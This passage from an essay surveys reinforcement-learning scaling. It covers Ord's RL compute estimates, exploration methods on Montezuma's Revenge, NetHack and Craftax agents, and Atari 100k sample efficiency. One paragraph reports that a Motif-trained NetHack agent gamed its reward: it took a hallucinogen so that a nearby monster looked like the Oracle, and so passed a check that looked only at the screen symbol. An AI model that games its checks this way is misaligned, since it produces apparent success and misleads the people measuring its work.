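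OpenAI's later model o3 fits the pattern. Across the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%. With ten times as much RL as o1, o3 also matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 used about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which Ord says would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL GPT-5 received, so the GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence.

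Ord then converts the result into GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which Ord takes to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so on this estimate a gain the size of one GPT generation would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

The second conversion is uncertain. One of the two estimates Ord cites for it comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In that paper, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex and found that ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search during play. At that rate, a hundred times more training would replace about 225 times more search, not 1,000, and Ord's method would give about 50,000 times more RL instead of a million. Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*,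 equates ten times more inference with about three to ten times more pretraining. With that range, the final estimate could fall anywhere between 10,000 and 100 million times more RL.

Even at the low end, these returns would be poor. Increasing RL added little to the total cost of training at first because RL started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025.

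### A higher price and a flatter slope

Ord's two essays report different findings. A commenter in the discussion of *How well does RL scale* points out that a constant penalty shifts a scaling curve without changing its slope. Suppose a skill score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given score, its curve lies 40 points lower, but the next tenfold increase still adds 10 points.

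The distinction affects whether RL from scratch could overtake pretraining. With a constant penalty, an agent trained from scratch stays a fixed factor behind and could catch up if pretraining flattened out. That factor grows if the slope is shallower, but a shortage of bits could cause this only if the shortage got worse during training.

It may well do so, because models learn to write longer answers. One DeepSeek model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during its RL training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which would halve the slope. Developers could recover some of the loss by limiting answer length. Pass rates close to 100% also reduce the information in each mark, although harder problems would bring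 it back.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions whether the slope is known. The o1 charts contain only a few data points, and the version most people saw had no numbers on its compute axis, though Ord's later version of the essay reproduces one with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. The slope also depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard method for language models. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled, it would match the slope for inference, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100. But the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not hold at their scale.

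Epoch AI also disputes how long the high inference costs will last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token is higher, so the cost fell by about a factor of three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This answers Ord's worry about the cost of using models well, but it is little evidence of how efficiently they learn from reward.

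Straight lines are probably the wrong shape over a range as large as a million anyway. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B sets how sharply it improves. A comparison of slopes leaves out the ceiling, and raising the ceiling may be the main reason to do RL. Another commenter on Ord's essay objects that a model with more RL can solve problems that the earlier model couldn't solve with any amount of inference. Ord replies that most of this benefit still comes from longer answers, so users have to pay for it each time.

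Researchers can't yet extrapolate these curves very far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that S-curves and straight lines both fit existing runs almost perfectly, but that their predictions are highly reliable only up to about twice the compute of those runs, and only for mathematics and for average scores. Ord's million-fold figure is best treated as a rough warning that returns may be low.

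### What carries over to training from scratch

All the language-model curves start from a pretrained model, and the starting point changes what RL achieves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a case in which a larger pretrained model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to match a smaller one. An agent with no pretraining would presumably do much worse on the same tasks, but we can't infer from OpenAI's charts how fast it would improve with more compute.

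Jones's agents for the board game Hex learned entirely from self-play, and ten times more training improved their play as much as 15 times more search. For o1 and o3, ten times more RL improved performance only about as much as three times more inference. So RL training doesn't always have a low return, but Hex is an easy case because self-play keeps the pass rate near 50% and the search provides a target for every move.

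Jones's results also give an example of a shifted curve. Perfect play takes about seven times more compute for each extra row and column on the board, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that playing strength grows with the logarithm of compute at the same rate across board sizes.

Delayed rewards may have a similar effect. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, turned the labelling of handwritten digits into an RL task and varied the horizon h, which sets how far back the agent spreads the credit for each reward. The number of samples the agent needed was roughly a + b·h, a fixed number plus an amount proportional to the horizon. A longer horizon mostly raised the compute required and had little effect on the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Across their other environments, which included the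 video game Dota 2, that exponent was in a similar range to the exponent for models that learn by prediction. However, the digit task needed no exploration, and they didn't test rare rewards, which they say could also change the exponent.

The most recent measurements come from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, in which Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents from scratch on the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. They compared agents by how often each scored higher on the same levels, then converted the results into Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute gets the better score on about four levels out of five.

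The trend held fairly well up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, although the largest agents fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction. After 135 billion frames of play, the largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%. These results show that RL from scratch can improve predictably with compute when rewards are frequent enough to learn from. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of the roughly 10²⁵ that Ord gives for pretraining a leading model, and Elo points in a game can't be converted into benchmark scores.

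Zheng and colleagues also found that a smaller model overtook a larger one during part of training in Craftax. They suspect that the agents were forgetting how to fight while they learned to enter the dungeon, a more rewarding skill. An RL agent gets no more practice at a skill once it stops using it, whereas a model trained to predict a fixed dataset keeps seeing examples of everything in it. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers every environment, which makes it hard to forecast a general agent's performance from results in two games.

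Ord's count includes only the bits in the reward, so it leaves out what an agent such as Dreamer learns from its world model's predictions. If each step of a 10,000-step episode taught the agent a tenth of a bit about how the environment works, it would learn 1,000 bits from an episode whose reward gave it one bit. Prediction can therefore ease the shortage of information from reward without any human data. But these bits differ in value too, since an agent that has only wandered around one room can learn a lot about that room without learning anything about the rest of the building.

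## Experiments on exploration in games with rare rewards

An agent that gets no reward needs some other incentive to explore. Since 2016, researchers have tested many such incentives on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game set in an underground temple. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the player rarely scores.

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key in the opening room. To get it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* calculates the chance of reaching the key by multiplying the chances of getting each step right. If random play managed each step one time in ten, it would manage all five one time in 100,000.

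The 2015 version of DQN scored about zero on the game after training on 200 million frames, or 50 million actions, since the agent repeats each action for four frames. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that random play finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps, so a purely random player would have found it roughly a hundred times in a run of that length. But DQN played at random only early in training. After that, it took the action it rated highest nine times out of ten, and those ratings meant little before it had found any reward. It also learned from a memory of its last million steps and used each step only about eight times before overwriting it, so a few lucky episodes had almost no effect.

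Later agents did better without any special exploration method. In Burda and colleagues' tests, plain PPO averaged 2,497 points after about 2 billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Part of the progress on this game therefore came from better general algorithms and ten times more play.

### Rewarding the agent for new experiences

The simplest novelty bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a state, but exact counts are useless when almost every frame is new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model to give each frame a probability based on the frames the agent had already seen. If ρ is the probability of a frame before the agent sees it and ρ′ is the probability just afterwards, the estimated count is

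N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises a frame's probability from 10% to 10.89%, the formula gives a count of about 10. If the probability rises to 20% instead, the count is only 0.8, because a large rise means the model has been trained on few similar frames. The agent's bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new frame and about 0.016 after ten sightings.

With this bonus, a DQN agent learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, or about ten days of continuous play. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, although Burda and colleagues give the method's average as 3,700. Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to another algorithm, A3C, and tested it on 60 Atari games. The number of games in which the agent did little or no better than random play fell from 15 to 10.

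Another approach rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next and receives the prediction error as a bonus. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, so the agent has reason to explore elsewhere. Deepak Pathak and colleagues published a well-known version in 2017. Their model predicts features that help to identify which action the agent took, so that it ignores irrelevant changes on the screen.

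Methods of this kind have a known weakness, the noisy-TV problem. If the agent finds a television showing random static, it can never predict the next picture, so it can collect the bonus forever by watching. Burda and colleagues saw the same thing happen in Montezuma's Revenge, without a television. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent standing in a doorway therefore can't predict which room it will be in next, and theirs ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than PPO without any bonus. (They used random features instead of Pathak's learned ones, but had found in earlier work that the two usually perform about equally well.)

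Their alternative, random network distillation (RND), computes the bonus without predicting what happens next. One neural network, whose random weights never change, turns each frame into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the frames the agent visits. Its errors are large on unfamiliar frames, and they serve as the bonus. A random event such as a coin flip can't keep the error high, because the correct numbers depend only on the current frame.

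RND averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames, well above the average human, and 10,070 after 16 billion. Even agents that never received the game's own reward found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. But RND had mixed results on the other five hard games. It beat the average human on Gravitar and Venture, got about an eighth of the human score on Private Eye and did no better than plain PPO on Solaris. On Pitfall!, it scored −3, while the average human scores 6,464.

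Burda and colleagues also describe a limit of RND in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to open two doors at the end, which means leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easy doors brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the keys is too small to compensate. Their agents only rarely stumbled on the solution. They conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that depend on a series of coordinated decisions.

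### Going back before going on

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber identified two further reasons why novelty bonuses fail. They call one of them detachment. Suppose the agent starts between two unexplored corridors. It explores part of the left one, using up the bonus along the way, then switches to the right one. The far end of the left corridor is still unexplored, but the path to it no longer offers a bonus, so the agent may never go back.

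The other problem, derailment, happens when the agent does try to return. Most agents explore by adding random actions, which also disrupt the journey back. If 1% of actions are random and any one of them is fatal, the agent completes a 200-step journey only 13% of the time.

Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has reached, with a saved copy of the game at each one. It picks a place from the list, loads the saved game, acts at random for a while and adds any new places it finds. In the version without domain knowledge, a place is the screen shrunk to a tiny, blurry picture, so that similar screens count as the same place. This stage needs no neural network. In a second stage, an agent learns to repeat the best run reliably even when the game is slightly random.

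The second stage uses the method in OpenAI's post. The agent starts near the end of a demonstration and then from earlier and earlier points, much like the curriculum for the combination lock. OpenAI used this method to reach 74,500 points from a single human demonstration. Go-Explore finds its own demonstration, so it needs no human play.

Go-Explore scored over 35,000 points without domain knowledge, more than three times the previous best. Ecoffet and colleagues' 2019 paper reports over 43,000. The average rose to over 650,000 when they defined places by the explorer's position, the room and the keys collected. The search method was the same, so the gain of about 15 times came from a better description of what counts as a new place.

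These results depend on loading saved games, which a robot can't do in the real world. The version published in *Nature* in 2021 includes a variant that learns to walk back to the places on its list. This removes the need for saved games, but the agent must still be able to practise the same journey many times.

DeepMind's 2020 agents, Never Give Up and Agent57, used neither saved games nor domain knowledge. Never Give Up combines two novelty bonuses. For the first, the agent compares its current situation with everything earlier in the same episode, which keeps it moving. The comparison uses features trained to identify which action the agent took between two frames, as in Pathak's method. The second is an RND bonus that fades over the course of training. Agent57 adds a controller that decides how much to explore and how far ahead to look at each stage of training.

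DeepMind (2020) lists Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing as the four games on which earlier deep RL agents had consistently failed to score, although RND had already scored on Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play.

| Agent | Score on Montezuma's Revenge | Frames | Special help |
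|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 0 | 200 million | None |
| Estimated counts | 6,600 in the best run | 100 million | None |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 2 billion | None |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 400 | 2 billion | None |
| RND | 8,152 | 2 billion | None |
| RND, larger run | 10,070 | 16 billion | None |
| Go-Explore | Over 35,000 | Billions | Saved games |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | Over 650,000 | Billions | Saved games, description of places |
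| Agent57 | About 9,400 | Nearly 80 billion | None |

Agent57's score on this game is close to RND's, even though Agent57 trained for much longer. Its achievement was to do well on very different games with one algorithm. The algorithm still trained a separate agent for each game, and each game is small enough to explore thoroughly.

### Practising without a goal

Another drawback of novelty bonuses for training a general agent is that they disappear. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an RND agent visits a room until the bonus runs out, moves on, gradually forgets the first room, and then gets a bonus for visiting it again. The agent may see the whole environment during training but finish with a policy that visits only one corner.

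Their method, ROVER, rewards the agent for spreading its time evenly. In the simplest case, it adds up the squares of the shares of time the agent spends in each place. If there are four rooms, an agent that stays in one gets 1, and an agent that divides its time equally gets 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. ROVER trains the policy to make this number as small as possible, using a learned model of where each action leads. (They call this pretraining, but the agent collects all the data itself, so it is still training from scratch.)

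In a small U-shaped maze, the final ROVER policy visited 81% of the cells when it learned from images, compared with 24% for RND's final policy and 76% for random play. Random play beat most of the older methods here, but the maze was small enough for a random walk to cover, and the test measured only where the finished policy goes. Pratticò and colleagues present their experiments as a diagnosis of how such methods fail and leave larger environments to future work.

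An agent can also seek out situations in which it has many options. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. In a world without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can wait or move in four directions has five possible next positions, or 2.3 bits of empowerment. In a corner it has only three, or 1.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore moves out of corners and dead ends, which is useful preparation for many tasks.

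But Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* that empowerment stops being informative when the agent looks too far ahead. In their grid, an agent can get almost anywhere in 32 steps from almost any starting point, so nearly all positions have the same empowerment. They add up the values for many horizons, giving less weight to longer ones. Agents that first practised with this reward learned new tasks faster. However, the method computes the empowerment of every state in advance, which is easy on a small grid but infeasible in an unmapped world.

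Kevin Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with agents that received only goals to reach, without demonstrations or designed rewards. The agents learned from their own attempts which states tend to lead to which others. RL agents usually have networks of two to five layers, but these had up to 1,024, and performance on simulated walking and object-moving tasks improved by a factor of 2 to 50. Some new behaviours appeared only beyond a certain depth. This is encouraging for training from scratch because it suggests that some earlier failures came from networks that were too small. But people still have to choose the goals, and "move the block to this position" is much easier to specify than "find a useful theorem".

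### Craftax: a game with many small rewards

Researchers now use games that change each time, so that an agent can't memorise a route. In Craftax, the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. The game runs entirely on the chips that train the agent, which makes it practical to train for billions of steps. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) described Craftax as unsolved, with the best agent averaging 18% of the maximum reward. Zheng and colleagues' agent has since reached 54.0%.

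That result took 135 billion frames. The world model in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reached 7.09% after a million steps, a record for that amount of experience. The larger run therefore got less than eight times the return from 135,000 times as much experience. The methods differ, so the two results don't form a scaling curve, but they give an idea of how much experience the later floors require.

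Craftax rewards many intermediate achievements, and agents do much worse in a similar game without those rewards. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes a task in Craftium, a Minecraft-like world, where the only reward is for mining a diamond. The agent must first gather wood, stone and iron, in that order. Plain PPO made almost no progress. When a pretrained model wrote the intermediate goals and the agent got a reward for each, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence.

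An agent can discover some of these steps through curiosity alone. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict, using a representation of which states tend to follow one another. In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game with 22 achievements, an agent trained this way, with no task reward, unlocked more achievements than agents using RND or Pathak's method. This is probably the best evidence that learned curiosity can find useful skills in a game that changes each time, although 22 is a small number of achievements.

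### NetHack: a game that only humans have won

NetHack, an old dungeon game drawn in text characters, is a much harder test. It has hundreds of kinds of objects and monsters, each game generates a new dungeon, and death is permanent. A winning game usually takes people between 10,000 and 100,000 turns, and learning to play well can take months or years.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, 2026) trained some of the strongest agents so far that learned NetHack without human play. They chose five rewards: seeing new parts of the map, going back up a dungeon level, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. A controller sets the weight of each reward for the next 1 to 128 steps, and a second policy acts according to those weights. After 40 billion steps, the agent regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon, whereas plain PPO tended to keep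 going down and miss the side entrances. The agent also found a third branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next-best agent.

Giving the controller more kinds of reward to mix generally improved the results. Changing how much it valued distant rewards, and so how far ahead it planned, made little difference. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mostly from better exploration. They also state that only humans have ever won the game.

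These agents learned from random weights, but people gave them a lot of help. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that many earlier agents couldn't see the contents of the menus they opened. It adds the menus and the player's inventory to what the agent sees, and uses a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words in messages from recorded human games. It also replaces the usual reward, the game's own score, with a reward for each new map tile. A player can raise the score forever by staying near the entrance and killing weak monsters, but the map is finite, so an agent has to go deeper to keep earning the new reward.

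Hand-written programs did much better than learned agents in a 2021 NetHack competition, though none came close to winning the game. Learned agents have improved since then. Agents trained with the method in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), which Matthews and colleagues built on, were still improving after 30 billion steps with each of the three characters tested. But *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that hand-written programs, RL agents and language models all struggle to get beyond the early part of the game.

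Language models initially played NetHack very badly. On BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, where 0% is the start of the game and 100% is a win, OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 1.57%. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could learn from their own games. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after every ten games each model could revise its notes and tools for the next ten. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000 over 40 rounds, with most of the gain in the first 11. Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420.

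So Claude Opus 5.5 made most of its progress in about 110 games. Even if a game lasted 50,000 steps, Matthews and colleagues' 40 billion steps would amount to 800,000 games. Claude presumably also started with knowledge of NetHack from guides that players have written. But we can't tell which agent plays better, because Singh and colleagues report the game's score, which can be misleading, while Matthews and colleagues measure how much of the map their agent sees.

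The comparison is very different in FLOP. Even if the four GPUs that Matthews and colleagues trained on had each performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a whole year, the total would be about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of Ord's figure for pretraining a leading model. A pretrained model can do far more than play NetHack. Agents trained from scratch have struggled with NetHack, but that isn't evidence that they would fail with as much compute as language models get, because none of these experiments used close to that much.

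### Using a language model to decide what is interesting

Several researchers combine the two approaches by letting a pretrained model choose an RL agent's goals. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses models to propose goals to an agent learning Craftax-Classic. After 5 million steps, plain PPO scored lowest of the methods compared. Adding a model to propose goals raised the score, and training that model to propose goals for this game raised it further.

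Motif, a method from 2023, instead uses a language model to compare pairs of messages from NetHack and pick the one that suggests better progress. The agent gets a reward based on those preferences. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts what happened when Motif's developers asked an agent to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon whom earlier agents had often failed to reach. The agent succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time, but it did so by taking a hallucinogen, which makes monsters look like other characters, and waiting until something next to it looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the program checked only the symbol on the screen. Earlier agents hadn't found this loophole, so better exploration made the flaw in the reward matter more.

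These systems aren't trained from scratch, so the language model's pretraining counts towards their compute, though developers can spread that cost over many tasks.

### When almost everything is new

Rewarding an agent for novelty works well in Montezuma's Revenge because the game has few places to go and most of them lead somewhere useful. An agent that keeps looking for new rooms will eventually find the keys and treasure. This strategy stops working in larger worlds. An agent rewarded for writing text it had never written before could collect the full bonus forever by typing nonsense. A robot rewarded for seeing new things could do it by dropping gravel and looking at each new arrangement of stones.

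An agent needs to know which differences matter, and in the experiments with the best results, people usually supplied that knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues programmed Go-Explore to track rooms and keys, and NetHack researchers chose to count map tiles because they knew that players have to go deeper to win. A pretrained model can make similar choices for a new game without a specialist, because its training text describes what people find useful.

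An agent doesn't necessarily have to get this knowledge from human data. Entirely from its own play, the agent in Never Give Up learns features that separate what it can affect from what it can't. Such features would help the robot ignore a television but not the gravel, because the robot does affect where the stones fall. Animals explore the world without human data, but they start with drives that evolution has shaped, and no experiment here shows an agent developing comparable drives from scratch.

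## The sample-efficiency record on Atari and what it leaves out

Montezuma's Revenge is unusually hard for an Atari game. In most of the others, an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random soon scores a few points, so researchers can measure how much play it needs to get good. The 2015 version of DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Since 2019, researchers have used Atari 100k, a much stricter test that gives an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, compared with 500 times as much for DQN.

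Two hours is also roughly how long a professional game tester practised before setting the human reference scores, as Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) note in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. Researchers have used the same reference scores since 2015, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them. They convert an agent's result into a human-normalised score:

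(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human tester scored 30.5. One agent from 2026 scored 236.5, which is 815% of the human level after subtracting the random score from both. In Private Eye, the tester scored 69,571 and the same agent scored 100, or about 0.1% of the human level.

With results this far apart, the choice of average matters a lot. A few easy games can dominate the mean. The median is the score on the middle game. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

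### The record since 2019

SimPLe, the first agent to do reasonably well with so little play, had a median of 14.4%. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) present in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first to beat the human reference on average. Its mean was 194.3% and its median 109.0%, close to DQN's 220% and 96% after 200 million frames. Ye and colleagues report improvements of 176% in the mean and 163% in the median over the previous best agent, SPR, which puts SPR at about 70% and 41%.

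Most of the later scores in the table come from comparisons in three 2026 papers: *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues), and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues).

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | – | 14.4% | – |
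| SPR | 2021 | about 70% | about 41% | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194.3% | 109.0% | – |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| BBF | 2023 | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 242.8% | 128.6% | – |
| Simulus | 2025 | 160.9% | 73.7% | 91.3% |
| EASimulus (Peng and colleagues) | 2026 | 181.8% | 77.3% | 100.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% |

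Progress was very fast until 2021 and has been slow since 2023. The best mean and median in the table are two years old, and the best IQM rose by only 2.5 points between 2023 and 2026. Some newer records also cover a narrower class of agents. Peng and colleagues leave out agents that plan by searching, and Chen and colleagues don't compare their agent with EfficientZero V2.

An agent can average above 100% of the human score and still play some games worse than a person. In Zhang and colleagues' table, EfficientZero V2 beats the human tester in 15 of the 26 games but gets less than 35% of the human score in ten, including Freeway, where it scores zero. Four games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull) account for more than half of BBF's mean.

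The choice of games also helps. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes them as games that don't require advanced exploration or memory, though Private Eye is arguably an exception. Researchers still use far more play on harder games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains for 200 million frames on each of ten challenging games, and Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

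### How agents learned more from each frame

SimPLe learned to predict the next frames of a video game from the recent frames and the player's action, then practised inside its own predictions. Two other groups soon found that Rainbow, an improved DQN with no world model, did about as well with better settings, so SimPLe's results were weaker evidence for world models than they had first seemed.

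SPR added a prediction task to this kind of agent. Its network turns each frame into a list of numbers and learns to predict the lists for later frames. Researchers call these targets self-supervised because they come from the agent's own recordings rather than human labels.

EfficientZero combines self-supervised targets with planning. It builds on MuZero, which uses a learned model to search through possible actions before each move and trains its policy to imitate the search results. Ye and colleagues found that MuZero works poorly with two hours of data and made three changes.

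The most important problem was that MuZero's model learned only from rewards, values and the outcomes of its searches, which contain little information about how the game works. EfficientZero also compares the state its model predicts with its encoding of the frame that follows, which gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to learn from at every step instead of mainly a single reward.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each one, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, the player will clearly lose the point, but it is hard to say on which frame. Finally, because old recordings show what an earlier and weaker version of the agent did, EfficientZero uses their rewards for only the first few steps and then estimates what would follow with its current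 model. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the approach to continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints.

DreamerV3 trains its policy inside its world model and does not search before each move. At every step, the model predicts its internal state from what has happened so far, then revises the prediction when the new frame arrives. Training reduces the difference between the original and revised predictions, and also teaches the model to reconstruct the frame, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. Once the state predictions are good enough, the agent can practise without new frames. It starts from a remembered situation, simulates about 15 steps ahead and adjusts its policy to favour the actions that turned out well. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond those steps.

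Rewards can be hundreds of times larger in one game than in another, so DreamerV3 compresses them:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3 compresses rewards on a logarithmic scale, which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. When it updates the policy, it also divides the total rewards by their typical spread, but never by less than 1, so that it doesn't magnify tiny differences when rewards are rare. With these adjustments, the same settings work on more than 150 tasks, although each task still needs its own training run. DreamerV3's Atari 100k scores are well below EfficientZero's, and its best-known result is in Minecraft.

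BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster") is a descendant of DQN that keeps SPR's prediction task but uses neither planning nor imagined practice. Murphy ranks BBF's larger network as the most important improvement, followed by the number of updates. DQN updates its network once every four actions, while BBF makes eight updates per action, or 32 times as many.

Training so often on so little data makes a network fit its early experience too closely. BBF therefore resets the network's last layers to random values every 40,000 updates and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. This happens about 20 times in two hours of play. The agent keeps all its recordings, so it can relearn quickly from them. After each reset, it spreads credit for rewards over ten steps, which makes learning fast but inaccurate, and then gradually reduces the number of steps to three.

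The newest gains come from more specific fixes. Peng and colleagues train a world model to predict both the next frame and where the picture will change noticeably. Adding this to Simulus raised its mean score from 160.9% to 181.8%. Chen and colleagues found a feedback loop in Q-learning. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action. Because the next frame looks almost the same, the network also raises its estimate for repeating the action there, and the update rule then uses that inflated estimate as a target. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of 1 could grow into an estimate of 100. Their agent breaks the loop by excluding the repeated action when it computes the target right after a reward.

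### Paying for sample efficiency with compute

BBF trains for about six hours on one GPU to learn from less than two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero takes at least four times as long to train.

Much of BBF's improvement in sample efficiency over DQN comes from using more compute on each frame of play. DQN made 12.5 million updates over 50 million actions. BBF makes 800,000, only 16 times fewer, from 500 times less play. Each update also takes much more compute. BBF's layers are four times as wide as those of the standard network it builds on, which multiplies the arithmetic in each layer by about 16. That alone cancels the saving from making fewer updates, and BBF's image network also has 15 layers, compared with DQN's three. BBF therefore probably uses at least as much compute as DQN in total, and at least 500 times as much per frame.

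These amounts of compute are still small. Six hours on an A100, the GPU used in these tests, is less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, under a millionth of Ord's figure for pretraining a leading model. But Atari 100k limits how much an agent can play, not how much compute it can use, so the record is weak evidence that training from scratch needs less compute than it used to.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive version of BBF, with two updates per action. Training five networks together and averaging their estimates raised the IQM from 84% to 96% but took 8.11 times as much computation, partly because every update to each network uses estimates from all five. Making a single network about as large as the five combined took 14 times as much computation and lowered the IQM to 72%, probably because the larger network overfitted. More compute can still reduce the amount of play an agent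 needs, but the gains are modest and depend on how researchers use it.

The two-hour limit also leaves out the experience that went into designing the agent. To find out which parts of BBF mattered, Schwarzer and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version 15 times on each of the 26 games. Each version took 390 runs, or 30 days of play, and the researchers learned from those runs even though the final agent didn't. This is a normal way to do research, but it means that the two hours cover only the training of a finished algorithm on games its designers already knew well.

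### How much people rely on what they already know

The tester already knew what ladders, keys and monsters were, so an agent that matches the tester after two hours does not necessarily learn at the same speed as a person. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps.

Researchers built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then changed how the game looked while keeping its structure and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The players knew the controls were the arrow keys but weren't told the goal.

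| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
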